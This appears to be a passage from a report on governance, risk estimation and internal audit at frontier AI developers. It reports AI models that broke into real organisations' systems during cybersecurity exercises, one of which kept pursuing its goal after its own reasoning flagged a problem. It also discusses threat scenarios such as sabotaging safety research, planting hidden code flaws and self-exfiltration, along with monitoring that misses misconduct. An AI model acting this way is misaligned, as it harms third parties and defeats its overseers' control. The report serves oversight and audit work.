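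Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of a chief risk officer's work, but also interprets the policy, is responsible for carrying it out, approves development and deployment decisions under it, and receives reports of breaches. Under the IIA's rules, an internal auditor could not hold this combination of duties. Anthropic has added some safeguards. Staff can report a breach to another executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one director. At least 200 employees see the full report. Until July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance did, but Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

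Anthropic also promises in its policy to hold regular internal reviews of how it carries the policy out, but does not require the reviewers to be independent of management. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

The trustees can demand an external review of a Risk Report, and they approve the choice of reviewers. The board and the Trust must both approve the report itself only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Requiring more approval for that argument makes sense, because a company in a dangerous enough industry can use it to justify almost anything. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role". If the two executives do, they also decide whether they need approval from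 the board and the Trust.

### What version 3.0 gave up

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

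Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own commitments at the highest threshold, where AI could do the work of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that companies make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own commitments are to pursue ambitious security research projects, log its AI development thoroughly, and systematically test how its models behave.

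Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic's new policy "abandons unilateral commitments" to slow down or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays this criticism and Dario Amodei's reply, in which he pointed to decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly.

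Anthropic's main defence of its policy change is that the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models. It accepts that this situation had not arisen when it changed the policy. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, but any company has that freedom, and the statement contains no commitment that an auditor could test.

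Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models at that highest threshold. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic lacks a clear lead and at least one competitor cannot make that argument, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

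I think Anthropic's reasoning about rivals could be right in a particular case. But the claim that a pause would make the world more dangerous is itself an estimate of risk, and it comes from people who work for the company that would gain from continuing. A risk team should have to estimate the risks of both pausing and continuing, with the same care and over the same period.

Anthropic has also changed some of its thresholds. Its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report concedes that the company's models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold, though they might have met the old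 one.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. By early November 2026, in documents for its planned stock market listing, the company expected it might soon meet the definition and was considering further changes to the policy, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*.

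thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to rewrite one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act if an obviously dangerous model falls just short. A sensible company might well behave like that. Outsiders would then be relying on its good sense, which is what a written threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

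### Who can say no at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior people from across the company, reviews both and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse the decision.

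OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reviewers judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. They do not have to estimate the probability of severe harm.

On paper, OpenAI's board has a clearer right to overrule management than Anthropic's trustees do. An October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general strengthened the board's safety committee by confirming that it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own thresholds. OpenAI's internal safety advisers are less independent, because the leaders they advise also appoint them. A director who wants to reverse a decision would probably need one of those advisers to explain why it was wrong.

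After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework and moved its main reviews earlier. Its September guidelines would have senior leaders approve a safety case before a training run continues, and by November a model needed one review before internal use and another before release. More people can now stop the work, and sooner. But the people named in the guidelines are still managers, so the change strengthens internal challenge more than it adds assurance.

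OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Treating an unclear result as a reason for caution puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't require agreement on a probability. Similarly, a few months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but found this so hard to establish that it wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

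### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must judge adequate before the model is released. The company applies a similar review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An earlier version named the bodies that might approve plans for handling such models, including the company's own AGI Safety Council. These bodies can question the plans as experts, but they are part of the company whose models they review.

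Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts with particular catastrophes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. If it would and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would help substantially but not decisively, Meta does not release it. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, and reviewers from several disciplines can join them. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

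xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used actual numbers in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For example, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests about dangerous topics, and had to lie in fewer than half of the trials in a test of honesty. An auditor can check such limits easily, but they are test scores, and a model that lies in 49% of trials would pass. The framework makes named "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, which is first-line work. According to thezvi, Musk said in 2026 that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Under the Three Lines Model, everyone who builds a model is indeed responsible for its risks, but somebody else still has to challenge their judgement.

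### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and OpenAI received 0% on the criterion for quantifying its risk tolerance.

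The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the 12 companies scored 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. In 2023, Schuett had found no public evidence of either role at frontier developers, so their published frameworks had changed little in this respect.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, no company scored above C+ overall or above D on existential safety, which is largely about whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very capable AI under control.

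Both exercises rely on what companies publish or tell the graders, so they don't directly assess what companies do. A company that employs good auditors but never mentions them in its framework would score badly. It is more dangerous to give a company credit for protections that are not fully in place. Throughout 2025, Anthropic's documents described strong filters against biological weapons, and anyone grading those documents would have given the company credit for the filters, but they were switched off for one large group of users.

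### How a missing filter changed a rating

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, separate AI programs that scan conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It first released models with these protections in May 2025. The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where paid contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

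The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the company's records would have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. The company thinks an attacker could probably have been hired as a contractor.

To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

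This is reassuring, but reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. An auditor would want a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or a trial in which staff hid harmful conversations among ordinary ones and counted how many the model found.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it still raised its rating of the risk at the time of its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) from "very low" to "low". The report did not cover the contractor platforms at all, and finding this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar ones it did not know about. Anthropic was right to draw this lesson, because the discovery was evidence about the quality of the assessment, apart from anything it showed about contractors.

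Suppose that a company's classifiers stop 95% of attempts to get dangerous help, so the risk team assumes that 5% succeed. If 5% of attempts come through a route with no classifiers, almost 10% succeed overall. If attackers learn about the route and half of all attempts go through it, more than 52% succeed, even though the classifiers work as well as before on the attempts they screen. A team that estimates residual risk from the strength of a safeguard therefore also needs to know what share of use the safeguard covers and whether attackers can avoid it.

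### How the misalignment rating was built

The August report raised a second rating, for harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". News coverage concentrated on this change, which had nothing to do with the contractors. The rating covers eight ways a model might do lasting damage, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company.

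Anthropic divides most of the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in special ones. For each, it uses the same breakdown:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

A risk team could put numbers into this formula. Anthropic uses words.

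| What Anthropic assesses | Its rating |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act without the company noticing | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe unknown misalignment in most situations | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in special situations | Low |
| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or special-situation misalignment | Likely |
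| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown widespread misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Risk from misalignment that someone caused deliberately | Low |

Readers cannot multiply "unlikely" by "somewhat likely", so they cannot check how the individual ratings produce the total. The ratings also seem inconsistent in one place. thezvi notes that if the risk from deliberately caused misalignment is "low", the total cannot be "very low", because a sum cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

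The "very unlikely" in the third row shows what the words leave out. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, each with a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and tests of these models' behaviour each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments in deliberately producing it and the way the company trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each argument by itself would bring someone down to that figure from 50%. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply:

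1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 ≈ 1/441

The combined probability is then about 1 in 440. If all four arguments depend on the same assumption and add nothing to one another, the probability stays near 10%, 44 times as high. Several of Anthropic's arguments share the assumption that the models cannot hide misconduct from the company. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that assumption were false.

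The final step required judgement. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change.

That disagreement is public because Anthropic had one of its models, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal documents and messages. The model found that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, that a system for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had left out an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but, for lack of time, published the report without fully addressing them. The model had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, and its review is no substitute for one by independent people. But with free access to the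 records, it found these problems in 24 minutes, which suggests that the human reviewers needed more access or more time.

### What the words leave out

Anthropic's verbal ratings of the risk from misaligned behaviour form a short series:

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low" |
| April 2026, for Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than for earlier models |
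| August 2026 | "Low" |

By April, Anthropic's scale had no word for the increase in risk it needed to report, so its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) kept the old rating and added that the risk was higher than before. The series of ratings shows the direction of change but not its size. It would be consistent with a rise from 0.05% to 0.09% or from 0.001% to 2%, which a board with a limit of 0.1% would treat very differently. The ratings also don't specify a time period, so a director cannot tell whether "low" refers to the next six months or to the whole time that a model is in use.

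Anthropic introduced Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The reports contain many numbers, but these are mostly test results, which are becoming less informative. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The remaining measures suggested different amounts of improvement. thezvi reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, roughly a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a measure of how far it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

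Anthropic could keep its verbal ratings and also publish the range it means by "low" and the period it covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also questioned the reasoning behind a rating, finding that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks.

### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own models. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes one model that had been told it had no internet access and given no limits on what it could attack. The model treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

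Both companies had people whose job was to prevent this. They seem to have examined their models more closely than the environments the models ran in. A network that staff believed was closed was open, much as Anthropic's classifiers turned out to be off for its contractors. Someone could have found either fault by testing whether the safeguard was working, without a new theory of AI behaviour.

Anthropic's failure to notice the break-ins is as important as the break-ins themselves. Its case for a low risk of misalignment relies heavily on the claim that it would have seen serious misconduct, and thezvi asks how the company can be sure of this when it missed the three incidents until events at a rival prompted it to look. Suppose a risk team starts with a 10% chance that a model seriously misbehaves, and monitoring finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6% if the monitoring would catch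 95% of such models, but only to about 5.3% if it would catch half. The team therefore has to measure how much the monitoring misses, for instance by staging misconduct without telling the people who watch for it.

thezvi also thinks that Anthropic had been looking for the wrong kind of behaviour. Its eight scenarios mostly involve a model that intends to do damage, whereas the harm at OpenAI came largely from models pursuing an assigned task with no regard for anything else. Cyberattacks are not among the core threats in the August report either, although they are what the models had actually carried out.

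A company's explanation of an incident affects its next risk estimate. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but according to Calvin it later withdrew that statement. If the network setting was the only problem, fixing it reduces the opportunity for harm, and the estimate of the model's propensity to cause harm can stay the same. The Institute for Security and Technology says the model also kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. In that case, the team should raise its estimate of propensity too, and fixing the setting removes only part of the risk.

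OpenAI responded by tightening its research environments, pausing some training and adding the reviews described above. Anthropic raised its rating and published a frank account of its failures, which The Next Web found no rival had matched. It also finished an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in the classifiers. The system should make the classifiers harder to fool, but it would not have found the contractor gap, because the classifiers were not running there.

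US Rep. Casar's office has listed questions about the break-ins that it thinks Anthropic did not fully answer. They include how close one model came to obtaining money, whether anybody had warned the company beforehand, and whether the company can now confirm there were only three incidents.

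## How would internal audit check the risk team's work?

Internal auditors check whether the evidence behind a risk estimate is complete and whether the safeguards it relies on are working. They look for gaps like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

For example, internal audit might check one estimate for the half-trained model, using illustrative figures throughout. The board allows the model to add at most 0.005 expected successes a year for an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. At the latest checkpoint, the risk team reported 0.004, and an executive approved more training.

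### Planning the audit

Auditors cannot check everything, so the chief audit executive proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. In the method Gomez and colleagues describe, the executive scores the company's main risks, traces how each could lead to harm, and marks every point where a control should stop it. For a cyberattack that uses the company's model, those points include the tests of the model's hacking ability, the filters on its answers, the monitoring of its users and the decision to release it. Auditors could examine any of these points, but they give priority to those with the highest residual risk.

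In a sample list of risks, Gomez and colleagues give a score of 10 to the danger that a test misses a harmful ability, and 15 to the danger that a state steals a model's weights. But the score for missed abilities is rising, and the list shows no earlier assessment of that danger. A real company in this position would have good reason to audit its risk estimates in the first year.

The sample plan allows 100 days of work for an audit of cyber capability tests. A company with 12 checkpoints a year could hardly carry out 12 audits of that size, so its auditors might study one estimate in depth and run quick checks on the other 11. They should wait until after the decision to choose which estimate to study. Otherwise the risk team could take unusual care over the one it knew would be studied.

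Before looking at the evidence, the auditors write down the rules they will test. In this company there are four:

- The risk team uses every relevant test result.
- It records how likely it thinks each result is before it runs the test.
- It documents the reason for any change to a draft estimate.
- The decision complies with the board's limit.

The board or a regulator decides whether 0.005 is the right limit, but the auditors can object if the limit is too vague to test.

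### Following each number to its source

The auditors ask for the risk team's spreadsheet as well as its report. The spreadsheet multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chances of obtaining materials, getting the technical work right and carrying out the attack. If *s* is the share of the model's added help that safeguards remove, then

added risk = 20 × 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.04 × (1 − *s*)

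The team used 90% for *s*, which gives 0.004, so its arithmetic is correct. The auditors then trace each input to a document, a data file or a person.

| Input (illustrative) | Value | What the auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | Incident records support it, and an outside expert has reviewed them |
| Chance of obtaining materials | 0.1 | Six experts' signed estimates average 0.1 |
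| Chance of getting the technical work right, without and with the model | 0.05 and 0.15 | The team saved its predictions for the main test a day after the model passed |
| Chance of carrying out the attack | 0.2 | One expert wrote a short note at the previous checkpoint |
| Share of added help that safeguards remove | 90% | Two batches of tests support it |

The late predictions break one of the company's rules. The team may have adjusted them, knowingly or not, to keep the estimate low. The expert's note is allowed, but it is thin evidence for the 0.2 chance of carrying out the attack. If that chance were 0.3, the added risk would be 0.006, above the limit. The auditors should spend most of their time on inputs like this, where a plausible error would reverse the decision.

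To find any results that the team left out of its report, the auditors compare it with the computing cluster's log of every test that ran. The report covers two batches of 500 attempts each to get dangerous help from the model, and the safeguards blocked 900 of the 1,000. The log also contains a third batch of 250 attempts, in which testers let the model use its newest tools and the safeguards blocked only 150.

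| Results used | Share of attempts blocked | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| The two batches in the report | 90% | 0.004 |
| All three batches together | 84% | 0.0064 |
| The third batch alone | 60% | 0.016 |

Combining all three batches assumes that attackers would use the tools in a fifth of their attempts. Attackers who knew that the tools weakened the safeguards would probably use them every time, so the true figure could be closer to 0.016. Both figures exceed the limit, so the auditors can tell that the estimate has a problem without choosing between them.

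Next, the auditors look at how the estimate changed. The risk team's first draft gave 0.008, because it reused the 80% figure for safeguards from the previous checkpoint. Two days before the decision, the team that runs the safeguards sent the two favourable batches, and the estimate fell to 0.004. New evidence should change an estimate, so the fall is not suspicious in itself. They ask who proposed the change, what evidence came with it and whether anyone objected.

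The auditors also check whether late changes at other checkpoints tend to go in one direction. Suppose the team revised nine of its last 12 drafts and every revision lowered the estimate. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance that all nine revisions would lower it would be 1 in 512. The pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as engineers improving the safeguards between draft and decision, but the auditors would want to see the improvements.

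Finally, the auditors examine the decision. It appears to comply with the board's limit, since the estimate of 0.004 is below the limit of 0.005. The auditors confirm that both figures refer to added risk over a year, and that the team did not switch from an average to a median. Gomez and colleagues suggest other useful tests, including whether a company went ahead despite recorded dissent and whether it deployed the same version of the model that it tested. Engineers can check the version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and almost certainly changes if the file changes. At a training checkpoint, the auditors would compare the copy the testers used with the copy from which training resumed.

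### From a finding to a repair

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define a potential finding as a difference between the rules and what the auditors observe. The auditors then work with management to find the underlying cause. The missing batch might produce this finding:

| Part of the finding | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Rule | The risk team uses every relevant test result |
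| What happened | The team never received 250 of the 1,250 results |
| Underlying cause | The safeguards team chooses which results to pass on |
| Effect | With all the results, the estimate exceeds the board's limit |
| Priority | High |
| Action | Within 30 days, the head of testing gives the risk team direct access to all results |

Disciplining the engineer who left out the third batch would not fix the cause, because the safeguards team could still choose what to send next time.

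Training continues while the auditors write their report, so the chief audit executive should tell the executive and the board about this finding as soon as the auditors have verified it. The executive, rather than the auditors, should then decide whether to stop the run or switch off the tools.

Managers may disagree with the finding. Suppose the head of safeguards replies that the third batch was irrelevant because the tools were supposed to stay off until the next checkpoint. The auditors check the access records and find that 60 employees already had access to the tools. The IIA requires auditors to have a set method for handling these disputes, and each side can attach a statement to the final report. The directors would then see the objection next to the evidence against it. The report must also explain any limits on the auditors' work, such as a refusal to let them see the logs.

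Management is responsible for fixing the problems an audit finds, and the auditors have to confirm the fixes. *Audit Action Close Out*, a 2025 factsheet from the IIA's Australian affiliate, recommends tracking every action until someone formally closes it and reporting progress to the board's audit committee. IIA-Australia warns that slow fixes waste the effort spent on the audit. The accountancy body ACCA also advises auditors to agree in advance how they will treat partial fixes, who may close an action and what happens when a deadline passes. According to ACCA's *A brief guide to follow up*, some fixes need testing over time before auditors can confirm them.

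The auditors could compare the logs with the risk team's records at the next three checkpoints. They could also add a harmless dummy result to the test system and check whether it reaches the team. If the new connection covers the company's own tests but not its contractors' tests, the action stays open. Fixing the connection does not correct the old estimate, so the risk team still has to recalculate it, and the executive has to reconsider the decision to continue.

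### What to audit and who should do it

This audit covered the model's tests, the company's systems and how an executive reached a decision. Gomez and colleagues describe what a company would gain and lose by auditing only some of these.

*Model-level* audits examine what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. They also do nothing to protect the weights from theft. *System-level* audits test access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response in real use. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed, and the findings stay valid longer. These audits can show whether staff would notice an attacker getting past the filters, but not how often attackers succeed.

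*Governance-level* audits examine who makes decisions and what information they have. They are the cheapest and least disruptive audits, but they can miss what is happening technically. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but failed to fix a known software flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017. In the checkpoint example, auditors who looked only at governance would have found an approved estimate of 0.004, below the limit of 0.005, and might have reported no problem.

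The company also has to choose between its own employees and an outside firm to do the work. Employees know how things run in practice and can use the company's secure computers, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and must either take sensitive material off site or work without it. It may also want to sell the company other services. A company can change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

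Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can call on outside specialists. The executive understands the company, sets priorities and checks that problems are fixed. The specialists supply knowledge that the permanent staff lack and make the results more credible. The company can change the mix of specialists as its models become more capable. It can also restrict the most secret material to its own auditors, or to the executive alone, and let specialists work from written answers and checklists.

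That last arrangement protects secrets but provides less evidence. In the example, an outside biologist could judge whether 0.15 was a plausible chance of technical success without seeing the model. But written answers from the risk team would not have led anyone to the third batch, because the team did not know about it, so someone had to look at the logs. Shared work also needs clear rules about who is responsible for each finding, or the employees and the specialists may each assume the other is handling a problem.

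### How often to audit, and with what access

Companies commonly audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is often enough for frontier AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed the operation. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan from the summer could have had the wrong priorities by winter. Revising the plan every quarter takes fairly few resources, mainly the chief audit executive's time.

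Full audits every quarter would cost much more and take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident. For sudden problems, they suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which provide only limited assurance. At a company with monthly checkpoints, even these reviews would finish too late to inform the current decision.

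*Continuous auditing* can be faster, because software runs the checks automatically. For example, before the executive decides, a program could compare the test log with every draft estimate and alert the auditors whenever a result is missing or a late change lowers the figure. It would not detect poor expert judgement, and somebody would also have to audit the program.

All these checks depend on access to information, which Gomez and colleagues divide into four types.

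| Type of information | Example in the checkpoint audit | Security risk | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Low | Establish who should have made the decision |
| Procedural | The written method for estimating risk | Moderate | Judge whether the method is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Compare the written method with what staff really did |
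| Technical | Raw test results, logs, the model's weights | Highest | Check results without relying on the developers |

Auditors normally expect unrestricted access, but every extra person who can reach a model's weights gives thieves another target. A company can reduce this risk with a *clean room*, a separate computer environment with no outside connection and no way to copy material out. It can also limit how long auditors have access and how many questions they can ask a model. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine the hidden reasoning of two models for signs of deception.

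For the checkpoint audit, the auditors need the test results and logs more than the weights, and they could run any extra tests in a clean room. If the company still refuses technical access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### Reports from employees

The engineer who ran the third batch may have known all along that it was missing, and could raise this with the auditors, as Schuett proposes. The information would stay inside the company, which matters if it could help someone misuse a model. The auditors could also advise the engineer on other steps. Schuett accepts that internal auditors don't typically do this.

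Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small team. If only two people knew about the third batch, a manager could easily guess who reported it. The auditors should therefore look for other evidence, such as the log, so that their finding does not depend on the employee's account. The company also needs another channel for complaints about the auditors or about a director who oversees them.

### What internal audit could improve

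Schuett mainly argues that auditors can find weaknesses nobody else is looking for. Developers may fail to test for a dangerous ability, or run tests that are a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. To learn how well test results generalize, he suggests that auditors predict later results from an initial set and check the predictions. Auditors can also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether people apply the company's safety policy seriously or only as a formality.

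Schuett also expects internal audit to give directors better information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because some directors believed he had withheld information from them. Altman soon returned, and directors who had opposed him left. Internal audit would have given the directors a source of information that did not depend on Altman, though Schuett does not claim that it would have prevented the dispute.

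The limits he names are friction, capture and skill. Audits take busy researchers' time, and researchers may resist if they fear the auditors will find mistakes. But delaying a release to fix flaws may help the company. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. Capture is harder to deal with, even when the auditors report to the board. A chief audit executive who hopes to become chief operating officer has a reason to stay on good terms with the other executives.

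Schuett cites several studies that link internal audit to better results in other industries. Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) combined two surveys of the same organisations in Australia and New Zealand, one on fraud and one on how they arranged their audits. Organisations with internal audit were more likely to detect and report fraud. Those that outsourced the function entirely did worse than those that kept at least some of it in-house, which fits the case for an internal chief audit executive. Lin and co-authors (2011) studied 214 American companies and found that they disclosed fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls when their internal auditors were better educated and followed up earlier problems. Carcello and co-authors (2020) found that managers saw a larger fall in risk in audited business units than in unaudited ones.

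These associations may exist only because well-run companies hire better auditors. The outcomes are also imperfect measures, since an organisation that reports more fraud may suffer more of it, and managers may feel safer after an audit even if they are not.

Nobody could run the same kind of study on AI catastrophes. Suppose internal audit halved the risk per checkpoint from 0.1% to 0.05%. Among 1,000 checkpoints with audits and 1,000 without, we would expect 0.5 and 1 catastrophes, too few to detect the difference. The studies are more relevant to the ordinary failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as someone forgetting to switch on a filter. They offer little reason to think that auditors can tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%.

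### When the procedure is right but the estimate is wrong

An auditor can confirm that the risk team followed every rule and still leave the board with a bad estimate. Suppose there had been no third batch and the safeguards did block 90% of attempts. The risk team copied the figure correctly, multiplied correctly and reported 0.004. But it assumed that blocking 90% of attempts removes 90% of the help attackers get, which is wrong because attackers can try again.

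If an attacker tries ten times, each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, and one success provides all the help, then the attacker gets that help with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The safeguards therefore remove only about 35% of the help, and the added risk is 0.026, more than five times the limit. The true risk would be lower if the company banned users after a few blocked attempts. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would not ask about this.

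A company that already checks paperwork competently would gain more from auditors who can question the substance of a risk estimate than from better paperwork checks. Suppose 5% of estimates are seriously wrong because the risk team broke a rule, and another 5% because it followed the rules but made a false assumption. Auditors who catch 90% of the broken rules and 10% of the false assumptions leave 5% of all estimates seriously wrong. Catching every broken rule would reduce that only to 4.5%, whereas catching half of the false assumptions, and still 90% of the broken rules, would reduce it to 3%.

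Checking the risk team's work takes three kinds of knowledge. One person must understand probability well enough to notice repeated attempts, shared causes and averages that hide a dangerous case. Another must know the threat, whether biology or hacking, and a third must know how to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. Few people have all three skills, which is one reason for the chief audit executive to hire specialists for each audit. Schuett would recruit experienced auditors and teach them about AI, and recruit people who work on AI governance and teach them to audit.

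The board could test the auditors by giving them an estimate with planted mistakes. A SaferAI reviewer caught all three probabilities that Murray and colleagues had falsified, but a test for auditors should also include faulty assumptions, such as treating blocked attempts as prevented help. The share of mistakes the auditors miss would give the directors some idea of how much to trust a clean audit.

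The auditors also need enough power to act on their doubts. They should be able to order a new test without the development team's permission, in this case one that lets testers try repeatedly. They should also be able to commission a second estimate from experts who have not seen the first, and take the results to the board before management edits them. If the second estimate is above the limit, the board could require the company to stop until the risk team has explained the difference. This requirement should come from a board rule rather than an auditors' veto, so that the auditors remain free to judge the decision later.

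If the auditors made a second estimate of the risk themselves at every checkpoint, they would become another risk team, and someone else would have to check their work. Hiring separate experts to make the second estimate avoids this, but their agreement with the risk team is little evidence that the estimate is right if both rely on the same misleading tests.

The audit report should give separate conclusions about the risk team's procedure and its risk estimate. The auditors might have reasonable assurance that the team followed its method, but only limited assurance that the added risk is below 0.005. An overall grade of "satisfactory" would hide that difference from the directors, who need to know it before they let training continue.

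## What can outside auditors and evaluators add?

Internal auditors report to the board, so people outside the company rarely learn what they find. Outside auditors and evaluators can publish their conclusions, compare several developers and bring in knowledge that the company lacks. How much they add depends on what kind of work they do and how much control the company has over it.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

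*Testing* means running a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) used the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the tested settings.

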